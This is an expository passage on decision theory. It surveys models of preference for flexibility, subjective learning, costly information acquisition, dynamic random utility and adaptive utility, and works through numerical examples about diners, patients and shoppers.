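Dekel and colleagues solve part of this problem by allowing lotteries on the menu and requiring every later taste to satisfy expected utility theory. This is enough to separate the two sets of tastes in the table. Suppose a menu offers fish, or a coin toss between steak and salad, and we add a coin toss between fish and salad. With the first set of tastes, the new toss adds nothing, because a fish lover would order fish, a steak lover would take the steak–salad toss, and a salad lover would find the two tosses equally good. With the second set, the new toss is worth 1.5 under taste 3, while each original option is worth only 1. The diner will pay for the new toss only if she has the second set of tastes.

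To derive an additive formula, Dekel and colleagues assume that the agent's ranking of menus is complete, transitive and continuous, and that she is not indifferent between all menus. They also assume independence, which requires a way to mix menus. The mixture λx + (1 − λ)z contains every lottery formed by taking one option from x with probability λ and one from z otherwise. Independence means that if she prefers x to y, she also prefers λx + (1 − λ)z to λy + (1 − λ)z.

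Their argument for independence has two steps. First, suppose a coin decides whether she gets to choose from x or from z. Replacing x with y matters only if the coin selects that menu, so she should prefer the coin toss with x whenever she prefers x to y. In the second step, she chooses from the mixed menu before the coin lands instead of after. This should make no difference if she is certain her later taste will satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition and she does not mind when the coin lands.

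The resulting representation is

V(x) = ∫_S sup_{β in x} U(β, s) μ(ds)

Here β is a lottery, each U(·, s) is an expected-utility function, and μ gives each taste a weight. The supremum (sup) is the value of the best lottery on the menu, or the limit that the values approach if there is no best one. With finitely many tastes, the integral is a weighted sum. If she also satisfies Kreps's first axiom, all the weights are positive. Otherwise, the tastes she would rather not be able to indulge have negative weights.

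The set of later preferences is now unique (if it is infinite, it is unique up to the inclusion of limiting cases). To see why, suppose that a certain taste appears in only one of two representations of her ranking. Expected-utility tastes have straight indifference lines, so we can construct a menu with one straight edge for each taste in either representation, where the best lotteries under each taste lie along its own edge. If we extend the menu beyond the edge for the taste in question only, we add lotteries that matter under that taste and no other. The representation without the taste implies that such an extension never makes a difference. Since both representations describe the same ranking, the taste makes no difference in the other one either, but Dekel and colleagues allow only tastes that make a difference to some comparison.

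This makes it possible to compare people. If one diner wants extra options whenever another does, her set of tastes that favour flexibility must include all of the other's. That doesn't follow in Kreps's original setting, where the same ranking can come from a small set of tastes or from a larger set that contains it.

In a corrigendum, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) corrected two mistakes in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*. The first involved a more general formula that need not be a sum. The original paper had used a weaker form of independence for it, covering strict preferences but not indifference, and the economist Jacob Sagi found a counterexample. The second involved the additive formula, which needs a stronger continuity axiom: a small change to a menu must change its value by no more than a fixed multiple of the size of the change. Without this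 axiom, a ranking can satisfy all the original conditions and still have no additive representation. The axiom is unnecessary if the number of tastes is finite or if larger menus are never worse, so this correction does not affect the diner who only wants flexibility.

There is also a more basic objection to independence. Suppose the diner will want either fish or steak, and the dish she wants will be worth 4 and the other 0. She has no settled view of the chances, so she considers every probability of wanting fish from 0.3 to 0.7 and judges each menu by its lowest expected value. {Fish} and {steak} are then each worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. A menu containing only a coin toss between the two dishes is worth 2, because the toss is worth 2 whichever dish she wants, so she prefers this menu to {steak}. But the coin-toss menu is an even mixture of {fish} and {steak}, and since she is indifferent between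 those two, independence requires her to be indifferent between the mixture and {steak}.

*How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2012) recounts an objection of this kind that the economist Larry Epstein and his colleagues made in 2007. They argued that someone who knows her picture of the future is incomplete may want to hedge in this way. The objection is serious because the theory was meant to describe such people.

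### Probability or strength of desire?

Even if the diner satisfies all the axioms, her ranking does not show how likely she thinks each taste is. Suppose she thinks two tastes equally likely. Under the first, fish is worth 4 and steak 0. Under the second, fish is worth 1 and steak 3. The three menus have the following values:

- {fish}: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5
- {steak}: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
- {fish, steak}: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5

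Now suppose instead that she gives the first taste a probability of 1/3 and the second 2/3. Under the first, fish is worth 6 and steak 0, and under the second, fish is worth 0.75 and steak 2.25. The values are the same as before:

- {fish}: 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 0.75 = 2.5
- {steak}: 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 2.25 = 1.5
- {fish, steak}: 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 2.25 = 3.5

In general, we can replace the probabilities p(s) with any other positive probabilities q(s), as long as we multiply the utilities under each taste by p(s)/q(s). This doesn't change the product of probability and utility, which is all that enters the formula, so the value of every menu stays the same, including menus of lotteries. We could even give the fish-loving taste a probability of 1% if we set the value of fish under that taste at 200. Her ranking shows that she thinks she might want fish, but we can't tell from it whether she sees a good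 chance of mildly wanting it or a tiny chance of craving it.

This is the identification problem of state-dependent utility, which we saw in the example of the walker for whom every outcome counts double when it rains. Savage's solution is to use the same utility function in every state. Dekel and colleagues point out that this solution cannot be used here, because an agent desires flexibility only if their utilities differ from one taste to another.

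One remedy is to use something whose value does not depend on her taste, and Dekel and colleagues suggest money. Suppose an extra pound is worth 1 to the diner whatever she feels like eating, and a restaurant that serves both dishes offers her £1 off the fish. In both versions of the example, she will still order steak under the second taste, so she benefits from the discount only if she has the first. The offer is worth 50p to her if she gives the first taste a probability of 1/2, and about 33p if she gives it 1/3. We can work out her probability by asking what discount on the whole menu she would find equally good.

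This method depends on the assumption about money. If a pound were worth more to her on nights when she wanted fish, a high price for the discount would not show that she expected to want fish. We cannot use her choices between menus to test the assumption, because we could rescale the value of money together with the value of the food. The assumption may be reasonable for a dinner, but it is much less so for someone who wonders whether she will care about money at all in twenty years.

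Other economists have looked for further evidence. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, lets the agent's ranking of menus depend on observable states of the world to separate her beliefs from her tastes. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine her ranking of menus with what she later chooses from them. If she correctly anticipates her choices, the two together determine both the probabilities of her tastes and the relative sizes of her utilities. In the example, if she chooses fish half the time, the first version is the right one. Ahn and Sarver also characterize agents who fail to anticipate their choices because they completely overlook some of their later tastes.

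### Uncertainty about later beliefs

The diner could also want both dishes available even if her tastes were fixed, because she expects to find out on the night whether the fish is fresh. In *A Theory of Subjective Learning*, Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues (2014) study agents whose tastes are fixed and who are uncertain only about what they will learn. Their menus contain acts in Savage's sense, with payoffs already measured in utility.

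In their formula, the agent expects to have some belief π about the states when she chooses from the menu, and p is her probability distribution over these possible beliefs:

V(F) = ∫ max_{f in F} [Σ_s f(s)π(s)] dp(π)

The patient from Savage's model fits this formula. As before, she has the condition with probability 0.5, treatment A is worth 10 if she has it and 0 if she doesn't, and B is worth 6. If she expects to take the test that is right 80% of the time, she values {B} at 6 and {A, B} at 7. An observer who knows nothing about the test can tell from this difference that she expects to learn something.

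We cannot tell from one such comparison what she expects to learn. Suppose instead that she has an even chance of getting a perfect test and otherwise gets no test. Then there is a 1/4 chance that she becomes certain she has the condition, a 1/4 chance that she becomes certain she does not, and a 1/2 chance that she stays at 0.5. The menu {A, B} is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7, the same as before. To distinguish the two cases, we can replace B with a treatment worth 8.5 for sure. With the 80% test, A is never worth more than 8, so keeping it available adds no value. With a chance of a perfect test, the menu is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 8.5 = 8.875, so A is worth keeping.

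We can recover the whole distribution of her later beliefs by varying the sure payoff c. If we raise c slightly, the menu's value rises by that amount multiplied by the probability that she will choose the sure treatment. She chooses it when her probability for the condition is below c/10, so the rate at which the menu's value rises with c is the probability that her later belief will be below c/10. With the 80% test, this rate is 1/2 for every c between 2 and 8, because she expects to end up at 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability.

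Dillenberger and colleagues prove that p is unique in general. Five of their six axioms closely resemble those of Dekel and colleagues: completeness and transitivity, continuity, independence, that she is not indifferent between all menus, and that adding options never makes a menu worse. Under the sixth axiom, domination, which is new, adding an act to a menu makes no difference if the menu already contains an act that pays at least as much in every state.

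We can see what domination contributes by treating each act as a kind of lottery. Dekel and colleagues' theorem then applies and gives us a set of later tastes, each of which puts some weight on the payoff in each state. Domination ensures that no weight is negative, since otherwise she might later want an act that pays less. We can then divide the weights under each taste by their sum, which turns them into probabilities, and adjust p to compensate. After that, we can't rescale the weights. If we doubled 0.8 and 0.2, for example, they would no longer add up to one.

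The axioms therefore identify her beliefs only if we also assume that a sure payoff is worth the same to her whatever she learns. Suppose another patient gives a positive result a probability of only 1/3, but everything matters twice as much to her after a positive result as after a negative one. She would rank all menus just as the original patient does. Dillenberger and colleagues exclude this second patient by measuring payoffs in units of utility that are worth the same whatever the test result. This is Savage's assumption in a new setting. It is easier to accept for a medical test than for a change of taste, though some news does change how much people care about everything else.

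If we accept the assumption, we can sometimes tell which of two people expects to learn more. Suppose one patient prefers keeping a menu open to committing to a single treatment whenever a second patient does. Dillenberger and colleagues show that this holds exactly when the first patient's possible beliefs are more spread out than the second's around the same average. This is the statistician David Blackwell's criterion for when one source of information is better than another for every decision. The criterion does not rank every pair of patients. For example, the patient with the 80% test gains more from keeping A available alongside a sure 5, but the patient with a chance of a perfect test gains more when the sure option is 8.5.

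Dillenberger and colleagues also propose using the theory to detect insider trading. Suppose a company offers an employee either shares she can sell before the next public announcement or shares she has to hold until afterwards. If she expects to know only what the market knows, the right to sell early at the market price should be worth nothing to her. If she is willing to give something up for it, she may be expecting private information. They admit that she may also want the right so that she can react to unscheduled public news. The authorities would therefore have to compare what she would give up with what the market would pay for the same right.

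### Paying to learn

So far, information simply arrives. In a literature known as rational inattention, the agent chooses how much to learn and pays for it in money or effort. A menu's value is then the best she can achieve after subtracting the cost:

V(F) = max_π [∫ φ_F(p)π(dp) − c(π)]

The symbols have different meanings in this formula. Here p is a possible later belief, π is her chosen distribution of later beliefs, φ_F(p) is the expected utility of the best act on menu F given belief p, and c(π) is the cost of π. Her later beliefs must still average to her present belief.

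This agent violates independence, because learning is worth less when there is less at stake. Suppose taking the 80% test lowers the patient's payoff by 0.8. She values {A, B} at 7 − 0.8 = 6.2 and {B} at 6, so she prefers {A, B}. If we halve all the payoffs by mixing both menus equally with an act worth 0, the test would give her 3.5 − 0.8 = 2.7, while half of B is worth 3. She would then skip the test, and having A on the menu would no longer add any value for her.

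She can also violate Kreps's second axiom. Suppose treatment C, worth 10 without the condition and 0 with it, is available again, and the test now costs 1.2. Adding only A to {B} is worthless, because the test would raise her expected utility by just 1. Adding only C is also worthless. But with all three, she can take A after a positive result and C after a negative one, for an expected utility of 8 − 1.2 = 6.8. So A is worthless when added to {B} but valuable when added to {B, C}. This seems sensible, because the same test now helps her with two treatments.

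De Oliveira and Mensch (2026), in *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, which they first circulated in November 2025, ask when the cost has a particularly simple form. They call a cost posterior-separable if each possible later belief has its own cost ψ(p) and the total is the average of these, ∫ψ(p)π(dp). Most applications use costs of this kind because they make the agent's problem much easier to solve. An earlier paper by de Oliveira and other colleagues, from 2017, had already characterized agents who pay for information in general. De Oliveira and Mensch add two axioms:

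- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if she is indifferent between F, G and the menu of options they share, she is also indifferent between these and the union of F and G.
- Ignorance equivalence: for every menu F, there is a single act h that is exactly as good as F, and adding h to F makes no difference.

The first is a weaker version of Kreps's second axiom that applies only if the extra options in F and the extra options in G are each worthless on their own. The patient who pays 1.2 for her test violates even this version, with F = {A, B} and G = {B, C}.

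The second axiom resembles a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that someone finds exactly as good as a gamble. Here, h is an option she could accept without learning anything, and it usually has to pay different amounts in different states. When the test costs 0.8, {A, B} is worth 6.2, but a sure 6.2 cannot serve as h because adding it to the menu would raise the menu's value to 6.3. She could take the test and choose 6.2 instead of 6 after a negative result. A treatment worth 8 with the condition and 4.4 without it can serve as h. It is also worth 6.2 before any test, but it is worse than A after a positive result and worse than B after a negative one.

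De Oliveira and Mensch prove that an agent who pays for information satisfies both axioms exactly when her cost is posterior-separable and ψ is smooth enough. The smoothness condition rules out certain kinks in ψ. With such a kink, even a slight change of belief can cost too much to be worthwhile when the menu gains one option, but not when it gains two. The commonly used cost functions, including those based on entropy, all meet the condition. Given the agent's utility function, her ranking of menus determines ψ uniquely, so an observer can in principle work out her cost of reaching each belief without seeing what she learns.

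The first axiom is hard to defend as a requirement of rationality because the patient violates it for good reason. It works better as a test of whether a convenient cost function fits someone's choices. The theorem also carries over the assumption of a fixed utility function, so an observer cannot use it to determine whether the patient is trying to learn about the world or about what she wants.

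## Telling changed tastes from gradual learning in repeated choices

Someone's later choices can reveal more about her tastes than her ranking of menus does. Suppose a diner orders ramen this month and curry next month. She may have had a fixed taste and learned more about it, or her taste may have changed. A single switch fits both explanations, but a record of choices from several menus sometimes fits only one. *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) shows when this happens.

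### What an observer sees

In their model, an agent chooses from a menu in each period. Each option is a lottery over what she consumes now and which menu she faces next. She picks the option with the highest expected utility, but her utility function can change from one period to the next. Her choices look random to the observer because only she knows her current utility function. The observer sees how often people in a large population choose each option after each history of menus faced and choices made.

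Past choices are evidence about present utility because tastes tend to persist. We expect someone who voted Republican in 2016 to be more likely to vote Republican in 2020 than someone who voted Democrat, even if voting doesn't change anyone's preferences. The model allows any correlation between earlier and later utilities, but a past choice can matter only through what it reveals. So if two histories of choices reveal the same information, later choices must have the same frequencies after both.

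The first axiom, contraction history independence, applies this idea to menus with extra options. Suppose two shops with similar customers sell an organic and a non-organic milk, and one week the second shop also stocks another organic brand. That week, 80% of customers in each shop buy the non-organic milk. The new brand took no customers from the non-organic milk, so the people who bought that milk have the same mix of tastes in both shops. If both shops stock only the original two brands the following week, the share of these people who buy the non-organic milk again must be the same in both shops. The axiom rules out the "mere exposure" effect, where having seen a product changes what people buy later.

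The second axiom, linear history independence, is about lotteries. Suppose parents choose between two primary schools, and then between caring for their children at home and paying for a private after-school centre. The first school also offers a cheap after-school programme. At the first school, 30% of parents choose the private centre, compared with 20% at the second. An extra option should not make an existing one more popular, but the difference may arise because different kinds of parents chose each school.

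For the same reason, we can't infer from the second school's parents' choices what the first school's parents would do without the cheap programme. But if the first school allocates places by lottery, we can look at the parents who applied there and didn't get a place. Applying for a chance of a place reveals the same preference as choosing the school outright, and the axiom requires that the size of the chance make no difference.

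Frick and colleagues prove that some random sequence of utility functions generates the choices exactly when the choices satisfy these two axioms, along with a continuity condition and the standard conditions for random expected utility after each history. So far, utility may change for any reason, and the agent need not plan ahead.

### From evolving utility to learning

Further axioms describe an agent who foresees how her utility might change. With two periods, she values consuming z now and facing menu A later at

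U₀(z, A) = u₀(z) + δ·E[max_{p in A} u₁(p)]

where u₀ and u₁ are her utilities for consumption in each period, δ is a discount factor, and the expectation uses what she knows now. Frick and colleagues call this Bayesian evolving utility. It requires that she not care how today's consumption is correlated with tomorrow's menu, and that her choices between menus satisfy conditions like those of Dekel and colleagues, including Kreps's condition that extra options never hurt. She must also be sophisticated: extra options make a menu more valuable to her exactly when she would sometimes choose them.

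Many applied economic models violate these conditions. To make their models easier to fit to data, economists add a random term to the utility of every action, including keeping one's options open. Suppose a student has offers from two PhD programmes and can decide before or after visiting them, at no cost. If the random terms are independent, the model predicts that she will decide early more than half the time. When she decides, she can choose the larger of two random bonuses, and because she discounts the future, she would rather have the bonus sooner. An agent with Bayesian evolving utility waits, unless she is indifferent.

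An agent who is learning about a fixed taste is a special case. She has a utility function ũ that never changes but that she does not fully know, and in each period she uses her current expectation of it:

uₜ = E[ũ | what she knows at t]

This implies the averaging condition, u₀(z) = E[u₁(z)], for every z she might consume. Here the agent is learning about her tastes, rather than about the world as in Savage's model.

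Suppose she can commit now to ramen in both months, curry in both months, or ramen this month and curry next month. The axiom that characterizes this case requires that she never strictly prefer the mixed plan to both of the others. If she is only learning and expects to like ramen more this month, the averaging condition implies that she expects the same for next month, so ramen twice is better. The same reasoning applies to curry. Frick and colleagues prove that someone with Bayesian evolving utility satisfies this axiom exactly when we can represent her as learning about a fixed taste. The proof assumes that there are two lotteries she always ranks in the same order, such as one with more money and one with less.

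### Two diners with the same first choices

Suppose that Ana is learning about a fixed taste and Ben's taste is changing. Each of the two cases for next month has probability 1/2:

| | Ramen | Curry | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, this month | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Ana next month, case 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Ana next month, case 2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Ben next month, case 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Ben next month, case 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

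This month, Ana and Ben have the same utilities, so they would order the same dish from any menu. Both choose ramen from the full menu. If all three dishes are available again next month, both will order curry in case 1 and salad in case 2. An observer who sees many people like Ana and many like Ben will find the same choice frequencies in both groups.

We can tell them apart by next month's choice, when the only options are ramen and curry. Ana orders ramen in case 2, so half the people like her order it again. Nobody like Ben does, because he prefers curry in both cases.

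Ben lacks a property that Frick and colleagues call consumption inertia. If someone chose one option when another was available, there must be some chance that she will choose it again when only those two are on offer. Ana has this property because of the averaging condition. Ramen is better than curry by 1 for her today, and this has to be the average of the later differences, −4 and 6, so at least one of them must be positive. For Ben the later differences are −10 and −5, and no average of these is positive. The later menu has to be limited to two options because, as the example shows, even a learner may be certain to abandon her first choice when she has three.

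The commitment test also distinguishes Ana from Ben before either learns anything new. Ana expects ramen to be worth 6 next month and curry 5, so she commits to ramen for both months. Ben expects ramen to be worth 0 and curry 7.5, so he commits to ramen this month and curry next month.

### What the tests miss

Inertia is easy to satisfy. Frick and colleagues prove that if today's choices do not affect tomorrow's menu, and someone has Bayesian evolving utility, inertia is the only further restriction that learning places on their choices. Suppose 90% of the people who order ramen this month order curry next month, when those are the only two dishes. These people may be learning. Ramen is better by 1 for them today, and they have a 90% chance of finding curry better by 1 and a 10% chance of finding ramen better by 19, since 0.1 × 19 − 0.9 × 1 = 1. Or their tastes may be changing, with ramen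 better by only 1 for the 10% who order it again. Both cases produce the same orders, so only the commitment test can distinguish them. The learners would commit to ramen for both months, and the people with changing tastes would not.

Some changes of taste are undetectable with either test. Suppose someone today prefers ramen to curry by 1, and chance events will change her taste so that the difference becomes 3 or −1 with equal probability. She satisfies the averaging condition, so she makes the same choices from every menu as a learner whose fixed difference is equally likely to be 3 or −1. Violating the axiom therefore shows that someone is not just learning about a fixed taste, but satisfying it rules out only changes that she expects to go in a particular direction.

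We also cannot identify Ana's discount factor from her choices when her utility merely evolves, because doubling all her utilities for next month and halving her discount factor would leave her choices unchanged. If she is learning, the averaging condition rules out the doubling, so we can identify the discount factor, but this relies on the assumption that she is learning.

Inertia is also different from consumption persistence, the better-known pattern in which people who bought a brand last time are more likely to buy it now than people who bought another. Frick and colleagues show that persistence neither implies learning nor follows from it. If everyone prefers curry by next month, whatever they ordered before, persistence holds trivially but nobody repeats an order of ramen. Now suppose that 10% of the learners who first ordered ramen order it next month, as above, while those who first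 ordered curry have an even chance of switching to ramen. Both groups can satisfy the averaging condition, but persistence fails because ramen is now more popular among those who did not order it before.

The basic model also assumes that consumption does not change later utility, so it leaves out Stigler and Becker's opera-goer, who enjoys opera more because she has listened to it, and people who try things to find out whether they like them. Frick and colleagues extend the model by adding what people consumed to their histories. For example, suppose two groups choose the same lottery over concert tickets, and chance gives one group opera and the other jazz. Both groups revealed the same tastes by choosing the lottery, so if they later choose differently, the concerts must have caused the difference.

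### Adding beliefs about the world

*Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj 2018) extends the model to acts, whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. In each period the agent has a utility function and a belief about the state, and both may change. The observer sees what she chooses and then which state occurs.

This extra information matters when we want to know whether someone's beliefs are accurate. Suppose an employer hires more applicants from one group than from another, although half the applicants from each group would succeed in the job. He may underestimate the second group, or value its successes less. Hiring rates alone fit both explanations. If the observer sees him choose from enough different menus, she can work out which pairs of beliefs and utilities lie behind his choices, and compare those beliefs with the applicants' actual success rates. This works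 only if a prize is worth the same to him in every state, as in Savage's theory.

Duraj's main theorem uses four axioms. The first two adapt the history-independence conditions, the third requires random subjective expected utility after each history, and the fourth is a form of continuity. The axioms hold exactly when the agent's choices can be represented as those of someone who updates by Bayes's rule, according to her own view of how beliefs, tastes and states evolve. Her view may be wrong, but she must not have ruled out any state that occurs.

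Duraj defines a preference after a history to describe how the agent values future menus. The agent prefers one act to another after a history if the first is at least as good under every pair of belief and utility function that could have produced that history. For example, suppose a shopper buys non-organic milk when two organic brands are also available. Every utility function that explains this choice ranks the non-organic milk first, but some rank one organic brand second and some the other. The history therefore reveals a preference for the non-organic milk over each organic brand, but no preference between the organic brands. The relation is incomplete, even though the shopper may have a complete ranking.

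Duraj then asks what conditions such preferences satisfy if the agent correctly foresees how her beliefs and tastes may evolve, and illustrates them with a student who is unsure which career she will like. The first condition is Kreps's preference for flexibility. The second, weak dominance, compares an act with a menu that lets her choose any of the act's outcomes for sure. Suppose an internship leads to a job in finance if it goes well and a job in technology if it does not, each with probability 1/2. Whether or not it goes well, she thinks it equally likely that she will value finance at 10 and technology at 0, or the reverse. The internship is then worth 5 to her, while a menu offering a sure job in either field is worth 10, because she can choose after finding out what she likes.

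Once her taste has settled, she also satisfies strong dominance, which resembles Dillenberger and colleagues' domination axiom. Under strong dominance, an act adds nothing to a menu that already contains one at least as good in every state. A student whose taste is unsettled can violate it. If she has a 60% chance of valuing finance at 10 and technology at 0, and a 40% chance of the reverse, a sure job in finance is worth 6 to her now and a sure job in technology 4, but having both available is worth 10. In Duraj's comparison, one student learns her taste at least as quickly as another if she satisfies strong dominance whenever the other does.

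A student who expected her taste to change would want both jobs available for the same reason, so strong dominance can show when her taste has settled but not whether she was learning about it. In the special case that Duraj calls gradual learning, the representation again requires her utility for consumption in each period to be her expectation of one fixed utility function.

### Money now or a random payoff later

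Maggis and Maran (2020), in *Stochastic Dynamic Utilities and Intertemporal Preferences*, start from comparisons between a payoff now and a random payoff later. They want to represent people such as a fund manager who starts taking more risks after a market crash. Their agent has a list of dates at which she receives information. At each date i, she compares a sum g, whose value she then knows, with a payoff f that she will know at the next date. Four groups of axioms apply at each step:

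- The transition axiom makes the comparisons coherent. It requires, for example, that a preference given an event also hold given any more specific event she could know about by then, and that if she prefers the present sum given each of two events, she also prefers it given that one or the other occurred. She only has to be able to compare the two payoffs given some non-null event, because she may prefer the present sum after some news and the later payoff after other news.
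- More money on any non-null event makes a later payoff strictly better.
- A version of the sure-thing principle applies to later payoffs.
- Small changes in a later payoff do not cause jumps in how she compares it with a present sum.

If there are at least three disjoint non-null events at each date after the first, these axioms lead to a probability function and a utility function that depends on the date and the state. She ranks g now at least as high as f later exactly when

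uᵢ(g) ≥ E[uᵢ₊₁(f) | what she knows at date i]

If a present sum is exactly as good as the later payoff, its utility equals the later payoff's expected utility. This equality doesn't restrict how her tastes change, even though it resembles the averaging condition. The two sides can involve different sums of money, so the utility of £100 may rise or fall on average from one date to the next.

The theorem takes the agent's initial utility function u₀ as given, and Maggis and Maran interpret it as an attitude to money that she has shown in the past. Fixing u₀ rules out doubling her utilities at every date, which would leave every comparison unchanged. Each admissible probability function then comes with exactly one later utility function, apart from differences on events of probability zero.

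But we cannot choose u₀ freely, because it has to fit her comparisons. Suppose a later payoff depends on which of three equally likely events occurs, and she finds it as good as a present sum whose square root is the average of the square roots of the three possible amounts. Then £100 on one event and nothing on the others is worth about £11 to her now, and £100 on two events is worth about £44. So u₀ can be the square root of the amount of money, but not the amount itself, which would make the second figure twice the first.

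Even with the right u₀, many probability functions remain possible. In a simplified version of one of Maggis and Maran's examples, an heir can take cash now or a villa later. The villa will be worth 120 in normal times and 60 in an economic crisis. Her utility for money is now equal to the amount. Here are two descriptions of her:

| | Probability of a crisis | Later utility of x, normal times | Later utility of x, crisis |
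|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 1/5 | x | 0.5x |
| Second description | 1/9 | 0.9x | 0.9x |

On the first, the villa's expected utility is 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 30 = 102. On the second, it is 8/9 × 108 + 1/9 × 54, which is also 102. The two descriptions agree about every other later payoff too, which is the identification problem we met with Kreps's menus. (Two events are enough to illustrate the point, although the theorem requires three.)

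Under the first description, a crisis would change how much she cares about money. Under the second, her taste for money never changes, and she discounts everything she receives later by 10%. Maggis and Maran acknowledge that discounting cannot be uniquely separated from utility in their model. Even a long record of how often crises occur would help us choose between the descriptions only if we could assume that her beliefs matched it.

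## Learning what one's own preferences are

Frick and colleagues describe what an observer can infer from Ana's orders while she is learning about her own fixed taste. Ana herself has to decide what to order for dinner before she knows what she likes.

### Adaptive utility

The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed adaptive utility for such cases in the 1970s. Other theorists had already tried to allow for inconsistent choices with models in which utility varies at random, as Cyert and DeGroot (1987) recount in *Adaptive Utility*. Their own agent has one true utility function but is not sure which it is. She lists the functions that might be hers, gives each a probability, and values an option by its average utility:

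U(x) = P(θ₁)u(x|θ₁) + … + P(θₙ)u(x|θₙ)

Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, calls θ the agent's state of mind. The agent cannot choose θ, and experience changes only her beliefs about it. Houlding's running example is a shopper who has to buy an apple or a banana for lunch. She has eaten many apples but never a banana. Before buying, she can look at the banana, smell it, ask her friends about it and update her probabilities by Bayes's rule, but she can't taste it.

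Suppose the apple is worth 5 to her, and the banana is equally likely to be worth 8 or 0. The banana is worth 4 on average, so if she will buy lunch only once, she should take the apple. In a single choice, adaptive utility leads to the same decision as ordinary expected utility theory with the banana's value set at 4.

The two differ once she has to choose again. Over two lunches, two apples are worth 10. If she tries the banana first, she gets 4 on average, and the next day she can buy the fruit she now knows is better. That second lunch is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5, so the plan is worth 10.5 and she should start with the banana. This is Good's reasoning, with a first bite in place of a medical test. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987), Cyert and DeGroot describe such exploration as an investment that yields information. The more someone explores early on, the sooner she can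 learn her utility function.

There is some evidence that people explore. Houlding reviews a study by Erdem and Keane of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers buy unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they always buy what seems best at the time. But the shoppers in the first model are unsure about the brands, for example how well a detergent stops colours from fading. The result therefore suggests that people experiment to learn about products, but does not show whether they also experiment to discover their own tastes.

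Cyert and DeGroot thought that Allais's paradox arises because the classical theory leaves out learning about one's preferences, and that their theory of adaptive utility could explain fads. Houlding rejects both claims. To explain the choices in Allais's paradox this way, we would have to suppose that people learn something about their tastes merely by being offered two gambles. He thinks fads are more likely to come from real changes in taste than from changes in what people believe about their tastes.

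### Putting possible tastes on one scale

Suppose someone can go to a concert or stay at home with a book, and she is unsure which she prefers. She thinks two utility functions are equally likely to be hers. The first assigns 10 to the concert and 0 to the book, and the second assigns 0 to the concert and 4 to the book. The concert's expected utility is 5 and the book's is 2, so she should go to the concert. But the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so we can multiply the second function by 5 without changing the preferences it represents. The book's expected utility is then 10 and the concert's is still 5, so she should stay at home.

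The problem lies in the functions' units. Shifting a function's zero point would do no harm, because it would add the same amount to every option's average. With Kreps's menus, an observer knew how the diner ranked them but couldn't separate her probabilities from the strength of her desires. Here the agent knows her probabilities, but she can't rank her options until she knows how strong her desires would be in each state of mind.

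The computer scientist Craig Boutilier solved the problem for a special case. He assumed that one outcome is best in every state of mind and another is always worst, and he kept the utility of each fixed across states of mind. This assumption fails for the concert and the book, since the best option in one state of mind is the worst in the other. Adding a wonderful holiday and a night in a cell to the options would satisfy it, but we would then have to assume that the holiday is exactly as good for her in both states of mind. Houlding points out that we may want the strength of such preferences to vary.

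In his own method, she compares pairs of an outcome and a state of mind. The best pair gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. She places every other pair between them using gambles, just as we placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Suppose the best pair is attending the concert as a concert-lover, and the worst is attending it as someone who only likes books. If she finds reading the book as a book-lover exactly as good as a 40% chance of the best pair and a 60% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.4. The concert's average is then 0.5 and the book's is 0.2, as on the original scale. If the other scale is right for someone, they would rather be a book-lover with a book than a concert-lover at a concert.

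She doesn't have to place every pair like this, because two outcomes with different utilities are enough to fix the scale and zero point of the whole function for each state of mind. Houlding then argues that if her preferences over gambles between pairs satisfy the standard axioms, she must rank options by their average utility.

Nobody can play these gambles, because people cannot choose their state of mind. The comparisons resemble comparisons between two people, which ordinary utilities do not support either. Houlding also concedes that someone who could place every pair directly would already know all her preferences and have little use for a theory about learning them.

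The method is easy to apply in the fruit example because the shopper is unsure only about how much she likes bananas. Houlding suggests describing one state of mind as liking bananas as much as one's favourite food, and another as disliking them as much as one's least favourite. The shopper knows how good those foods are, so she can place the banana's possible values on the same scale as the apple's. But someone who wonders whether she would be happier as a monk than as a banker may have few familiar pleasures that she can expect to value equally in both states of mind.

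### Choices as small programs

The graduate with two job offers may be unable to list her possible utility functions, let alone give them probabilities. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) requires much less of an agent. The agent chooses among instructions such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM, otherwise do nothing", which the paper treats as small computer programs. Each program combines simple actions with tests, which are statements that are either true or false. The agent ranks some programs and can leave others unranked. She doesn't start with a list of states or outcomes, because the theory derives both from her ranking.

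McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When people read how many patients out of 100 survive, 18% preferred radiation, and when they read equivalent figures for how many die, 44% did. In Blume and colleagues' theory, "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are different tests, so someone can prefer surgery under one description and radiation under the other without violating any axiom. But someone who accepts that the two statements are equivalent has to choose the same treatment under both.

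The main axiom is called cancellation. Take these two lists of programs for someone leaving the house:

| First list | Second list |
|---|---|
| Take the umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it | Always take it |
| Leave the umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise take it | Never take it |

Whatever the forecast, she takes the umbrella once and leaves it once in each list, so the two lists have the same total expected utility. If she likes following the forecast at least as much as always taking the umbrella, she must therefore like never taking it at least as much as doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests.

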